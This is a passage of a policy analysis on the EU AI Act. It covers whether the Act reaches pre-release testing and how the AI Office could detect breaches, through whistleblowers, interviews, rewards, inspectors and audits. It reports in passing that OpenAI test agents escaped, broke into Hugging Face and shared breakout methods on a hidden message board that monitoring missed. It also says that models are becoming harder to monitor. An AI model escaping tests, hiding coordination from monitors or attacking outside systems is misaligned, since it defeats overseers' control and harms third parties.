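OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act did not apply to their tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, quotes Article 2(8) as excluding "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission also states on its website that the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release.

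Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reached a similar conclusion about the main model in that case. OpenAI was testing the unreleased model internally, so Article 2(8) excluded the test from the AI Act. Küsters also reads the duty to report serious incidents as covering only models on the market. There was therefore no clear channel for reporting the case to the AI Office, although the riskiest tests take place before release.

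#### The Commission's argument

The Commission accepts part of this. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an anonymous official told Euronews. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide and has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

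The comparison explains why the EU would want to act, but it does not fit the wording of Article 2(8) very well. The exclusion depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, which normally means supplying it to somebody, and a company whose agent breaks out has not done that. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts like placing on the market, and that using the Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

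Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in "real world conditions". The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An escape would be hard to fit into this definition, which describes a planned trial.

#### Models already on the market

The Commission has a stronger argument in the Hugging Face case, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. Article 2(8) excludes only testing before a model is placed on the market, so the exclusion would not cover a new test of a released model. OpenAI would have to show that it was testing a version different enough to count as a separate model.

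Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) counts as one model. If OpenAI built its internal research model from the same run as a released model, the Commission could treat both as one model that was already on the market. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they give the Office a good reason to ask how the research model was trained.

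Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An escape by a newly trained, unreleased model would be the hardest case.

#### Internal use

Apollo Research makes another argument for applying the Act to unreleased models. It argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) ends once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. A developer that has started using a model for its own work could therefore be subject to the Act even if no customer has access. Andrš likewise warned companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house.

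This argument may not apply to a model that OpenAI uses only in San Francisco, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union". OpenAI could also say that deployment has not begun if it is still only testing the model.

#### Duties across a model's life

The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate each model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this because it refers to risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use.

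The cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties also appear to apply before release. The Act's preamble calls for cybersecurity protection throughout a model's life, where appropriate, and for reports of serious incidents that result from the "development or use" of a model. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can also arise during training. The duties to inform downstream companies and publish a training summary matter mainly once the model is on the market.

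These duties are hard to reconcile with a complete exemption for development. A court could give effect to both by applying the life-cycle duties to any model that eventually reaches the market and exempting models that never do. The company would then have to assess risks during training, before it knew whether it would release the model. But a dangerous research model that stayed inside the company would still be exempt.

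#### What the dispute means for the inquiry

The Office can continue its inquiry without settling the question. OpenAI and Anthropic both have systemic-risk models on the EU market and must show that they manage their risks. An escape during a test gives some evidence of how well a company contains and monitors its models in general, even if the escape breaks no rule. If either company refused to answer, it would have to argue that the information was not necessary for checking its compliance.

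A fine for the incidents themselves would be harder to defend, because the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened before the power to fine took effect. The RubyGems attack may be different, because if OpenAI had a duty to report it and had still not done so after 2 August, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing.

The legal dispute also makes a recall less useful. The Office could restrict GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, but it can't recall a research model that was never sold there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can also say they have fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, and possibly restricting a model's internet access until its safety problems are fixed.

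### How each case reached the Office

Most of what the Office knows about the incidents seems to have come from the companies or from outsiders who published their findings.

| Matter | Who revealed it | How the Office learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training summaries | Anyone can check | Apparently its own checks and unanswered informal questions |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI told the Commission of its role |
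| Intrusions at three companies | Anthropic | Anthropic told the Commission |
| Takeover of the wiki | Outside researchers | OpenAI's incident report, date unknown |
| RubyGems attack | Outside researchers | Unknown, but OpenAI filed no report |
| Models becoming harder to monitor | Unknown | "Reports" that the Commission has not identified |

The Scientific Panel also discussed loss of control and monitorability with Virkkunen at a special meeting on 9 October, which the European Commission lists on its website. The panel may have helped shape the November questions, but the Commission had known about the main incidents since July. The outside evaluator METR didn't publish its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in until 26 August, so neither METR nor the panel was the original source.

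Company disclosure works only if the company notices the problem and decides to report it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's test agents had been using an improvised message board to share ways to break out. According to Küsters, the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour missed this, and OpenAI discovered it about two months later through an unrelated outage. In the RubyGems case, the Office never received the report it expected.

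No published account of these cases mentions a report through the Whistleblower Tool or an interview with a company's staff. The Office would keep a tip confidential, so it may have received one anyway.

At the October meeting, members of the Scientific Panel said that inadequate security and safety practices at leading AI companies raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

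## How much non-compliance the AI Office can expect to find

Nobody knows how many breaches of the AI Act there are, so nobody can calculate what share the AI Office finds. Other whistleblower programmes give some idea of how often insiders come forward and how often their reports lead to an investigation.

### Insider reports elsewhere

Employees reveal only a minority of known corporate frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds that took place between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. It used about 800 news articles per case to identify who revealed the fraud. Employees revealed 17% of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

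The employees' true share may be higher, because a journalist who broke a story may have had a secret tip from an insider. The study also leaves out frauds that no insider reported and no outsider noticed.

Insiders probably matter more at AI companies. Analysts and investors can examine a listed company's published accounts, but the AI Act doesn't require developers to publish their safety tests.

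The SEC pays for information and receives far more tips than any EU tool. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent about 12,000. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, or about one award for every 300 tips if those two people's tips are excluded. The share of useful tips is higher, because the SEC pays only when a case leads to sanctions above $1 million.

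The European Commission's whistleblower tool for competition cases receives about 100 messages a year, and its tool for the Digital Markets Act receives the equivalent of about 30 a year. The Commission does not appear to have published how many of these messages led to a case. At Denmark's competition authority, which used the same software, about 10% of anonymous submissions led to follow-up investigations, and some of those led to dawn raids, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Launches Competition Law Anonymous Whistleblower Tool* (2017).

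If the AI Office received 30 reports a year and followed up 10% of them, tips would lead to about three investigations. That would be useful for a small office, but the estimate relies on an old figure from another country and another field of law.

Competition officials also learn about cartels from members who confess. Under a leniency programme, the first member to do so can escape a fine. Stephan (2017) wrote that the Commission's programme accounted for about two-thirds of the cartels the Commission uncovered. The AI Office lacks this source of information, because a company that hides a safety test usually has no accomplice that might confess first.

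### Why AI company staff stay silent

No survey appears to have measured how many AI company employees would write to a regulator. The closest is a Movchan Agency survey, reported in October in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% cited fear of losing shares.

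Movchan published the survey on its own blog, and the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. Silence in a meeting is also a poor guide to what people would tell a regulator. Some may find it easier to fill in an anonymous form than to contradict their manager in front of colleagues, while others may find the form much more frightening.

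AIWI and Coventry University have designed a more careful survey for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It asks about barriers to speaking up and about reporting channels, but AIWI does not appear to have published any results.

Interviews described in *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggest that many current and former insiders at leading AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, which would be harder to prove in court than a dismissal. Employees who don't know their own company's procedures are unlikely to know about the AI Office's online whistleblower form.

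Who runs the channel matters too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's internal channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases of people who did report, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases cover 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of them, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40%. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers did suffer retaliation. Half first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it.

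The sample is small and consists of well-known cases. It also leaves out everyone who stayed silent, whose fears were presumably at least as strong.

### The chance that someone reports

In a simple model, the chance that the Office receives a report of a breach depends on how many people know about it. Suppose n people know, and each reports it with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

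The values of q in this table are only illustrative, because nobody has measured it:

| Chance that each person reports | 2 people know | 6 people know | 20 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 2% | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 4% | 8% | 22% | 56% |

In the earlier example of the hidden biological test, six people had seen the results. If each had a 2% chance of reporting the test, the Office would have about a one-in-nine chance of hearing about it.

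A 2% chance that any one person who knows about a breach reports it could mean that half of those people have heard of the Whistleblower Tool, half of those realise that the company may be breaking EU law, and 8% of those are willing to report it. If everyone had heard of the tool, the 2% would double to 4%, and the chance of a report from a group of 20 would rise from 33% to 56%. Telling staff about the tool once a year could therefore make a report much more likely for very little money. But if a widely reported dismissal halved the share of people willing to report, the group's chance of producing a report would fall from 33% to 18%.

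A company can also reduce n by restricting access to information. If only six people may read a test report instead of 20, the chance of a tip falls from 33% to 11%. Each of the six would have to be more than three times as likely to report to bring the chance back to 33%. Companies often have good reasons to restrict access, such as preventing the spread of instructions for making a weapon, so officials can't treat secrecy as a sign of guilt.

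The model's weakest assumption is that people decide independently. Colleagues have the same managers, hear the same legal advice and often own shares in the same company. Suppose that nobody in nine teams out of ten would ever report, and that each person in the tenth has a 20% chance of doing so. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a report from a randomly chosen team of 20 falls from 33% to about 10%, while the chance from a team of two hardly changes.

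People may also leave reporting to their colleagues. If each of 20 engineers assumes that a colleague has already written to the Office, each becomes less likely to write. A first report might encourage others and so give the Office better evidence, but this can only happen once someone has reported.

### When weak reports hide a strong one

More reports can make the strong ones harder to find. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* examines this problem by comparing a whistleblowing system run by an agency with one in which whistleblowers bring their own cases to court, where judges can help screen out weak claims. The AI Act has no such court route, so the Office has to do all the screening itself.

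Suppose the Office receives 30 reports in a year, five of which describe serious breaches. The intake staff pass on four of the five serious reports and five of the 25 weak ones, so the AI safety unit receives nine. Each takes a specialist about two weeks to check. One specialist working only on these reports can check about 20 a year, so the unit checks all nine and finds four serious breaches.

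Now suppose that publicity brings in another 170 weak reports and no strong ones. The intake staff make mistakes at the same rate as before, so they pass on four strong reports and 39 weak ones. The specialist still has time for only 20 of these 43. If the strong reports don't stand out, the specialist will reach about two of the four on average.

For the hidden test that six people know about, the chance that someone reports it and a specialist checks the report would be about 9% in the quiet year and 4% in the busy one. After that check, the Office would still have to prove the breach.

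Officials can do better than choosing reports at random. They can start with those about the most capable models, and take two separate accounts of the same test more seriously than one. They can also set aside obvious repeats quickly, which presumably helps the SEC with the 12,000 tips from two people. But anyone can now use a language model to invent a detailed report in seconds, so technical vocabulary is no longer a good sign that the sender is an insider.

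### Which breaches the Office is likely to find

The chance of detection depends heavily on the kind of breach. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the Office's powers and its first cases.

| Breach | Who could notice it | Chance that the Office finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training summary | Anyone | High |
| Safety test left out of the documents | The few people who saw it | Low without a tip |
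| Weak security | Engineers, evaluators or attackers | Medium |
| Unreported incident that affected outsiders | Victims, outside researchers and staff | Medium to high |
| Unreported incident inside the company | Staff | Low |
| Risk that nobody in the company noticed | Independent testers, if anyone | Very low |

Officials can tell without help from insiders that a training summary is missing, but checking whether a published one is accurate takes more work.

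An omitted safety test leaves traces in computing records and meeting invitations, but officials need a reason to look for them. By contrast, dozens of engineers may know about weak security, though each may see a badly protected server as a routine repair rather than a breach of EU law. The Office can also check security directly during an evaluation.

Several of the 2026 incidents became public because AI agents affected outsiders such as Hugging Face. If an agent misbehaves entirely within a company's own network, there may be no outside victim to complain.

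Insiders can't report what they don't know. OpenAI took about two months to discover the message board on which its test agents had shared ways to break out. If nobody at the company knew about it during that time, even a fearless employee familiar with the Whistleblower Tool would have had nothing to report. In the model above, n would have been zero, so the chance of a report would have been zero whatever the value of q.

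Such gaps may become more common. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's own white paper describes its GPT-6 Astra model as harder to monitor.

A company that searched carefully for risks and still missed one may have met its duty to assess them. To establish a breach, the Office would have to show that the search was inadequate.

### Proposed remedies

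#### An interview power for models

The right to question staff now covers only inspections concerning AI systems. The EU could extend it to investigations of models. An engineer who would never contact the Office might still answer honestly if an official asked directly.

The power to interview staff would work best when officials already had a lead. Suppose 20 of a company's 400 technical staff know about a hidden test, and each of them has a 30% chance of revealing it in an interview. If officials interview five technical staff at random, they have about a 7% chance of learning about the test. If a tip lets them choose five people who know about it, the chance rises to about 83%.

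The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 and may not want to reopen it soon. Many of the most useful witnesses work in California, where the Office may be unable to compel answers. An interview could also force an anonymous whistleblower to either lie or repeat the report under their own name. Officials could reduce that risk by questioning the whole team.

These objections are weaker against a power to interview people who consent, including former employees. The Commission already has this power in competition cases, and it would be useful even in California.

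#### Cash rewards

The best evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from American healthcare. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in their sample collected $46.7 million on average.

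The difference remained after the economists allowed for other characteristics of the industry, though healthcare may still be unusual in ways they couldn't measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards helped expose frauds without increasing the number of frivolous suits. They found no evidence that the protection American whistleblowers gained in 2002 had any effect, but their data end two years later.

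Rewards may also deter companies from breaking the law. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research by Lee on US states that introduced similar rewards. Audit fees tended to fall by 5% for companies exposed to these laws, perhaps because auditors thought fraud had become less likely.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher share than the 10% to 30% the SEC offers, because they may be giving up very lucrative careers. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in their sample acted partly for moral reasons, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether money weakens such motives. Only four of the 30 had used a procedure that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how well rewards work.

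Business groups object that large rewards encourage employees to bypass their company's internal reporting channels. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) called for a $15 million cap on awards and a limit of 10% for people who sued without reporting internally first. The SEC addresses the same concern by allowing higher awards for people who used internal channels.

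Rewards are also unpredictable, so an engineer with a mortgage can't plan around one. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists awards of more than $255 million to 47 people, over four times the amount paid a year later. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 the SEC denied all 24 claims, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

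In the EU, a reward set as a share of the fine would pay nothing if the Commission settled the case through binding commitments. A fixed payment for information that led to formal action would avoid this problem. But any reward would attract weak reports. In the triage example, suppose a reward doubled the strong reports from five to ten but raised the total from 30 to 200. The specialist would reach between three and four strong reports, slightly fewer than the four in the quiet year without rewards. The Office would need more staff before it could make good use of rewards.

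#### Resident inspectors

An inspector who works inside a company can see tests as they happen and doesn't need to guess which document to request. Staff can also raise a concern in conversation without filing a report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s.

Koch and colleagues note that on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a related proposal, "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, "a great idea". They also stress that a company can choose what to share under a voluntary arrangement.

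Stationing two inspectors at each of five leading companies would take ten people, more than a quarter of the AI Office's present safety unit. Most would have to work in the United States, where the EU would need the companies' consent and probably the US government's tolerance. Inspectors may also become too sympathetic to company staff they work with for years, so the Office would have to rotate its inspectors. A pilot at one company's European office would be more realistic, although inspectors there might miss the most important tests.

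#### Routine audits

Routine audits don't depend on someone being brave enough to report a breach. An auditor could compare a company's list of safety tests with its computing records and ask about any gaps. The evidence from financial auditing is somewhat encouraging. Among the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, the share detected by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud.

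But the same study found that auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a similar reason to keep quiet. According to Koch and colleagues, major AI developers promised the White House at the end of September that they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but President Trump described the commitments only as "morally binding".

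The Office can run a modest version of this itself, because it doesn't need to suspect a breach before it requests information. Suppose it examined two out of ten systemic-risk models in depth each year, chosen at random, and each examination found a hidden test half the time if there was one. It would have a 10% chance of finding a particular hidden test in any one year and about a 27% chance over three years, more than twice the chance of a tip from the six people in the earlier example.

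Ongoing wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample typically lasted about three years, but a company may replace an AI model much sooner. Audits also take a lot of specialists' time, and a company that knows what auditors look for can prepare the paperwork. Even so, random checks look like the best option that requires no new law, because companies couldn't avoid them by keeping their staff quiet.

#### More staff

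The value of extra staff depends on how many reports there are to check. In the busy year of the triage example, a second specialist would let the Office check 40 of the 43 reports and raise the number of serious breaches found from about two to almost four. In the quiet year, the first specialist would already have checked every report, so a second would find nothing more in them but could carry out random audits instead.

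A better-staffed office might also receive more reports. Many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied doubted that anyone would act on what they said, and the two argue that adequate staffing would show that an office takes reports seriously. They also quote critics who consider the SEC badly understaffed, with only 30 to 50 employees to review tens of thousands of tips a year.

The AI Office's three intake staff are unlikely to face such numbers. The Office is instead short of people who can judge whether a biological or cyber test was sound, who are the hardest to hire on EU salaries. Only they could look for risks that a company's own researchers have missed, which neither rewards nor interviews would reveal.
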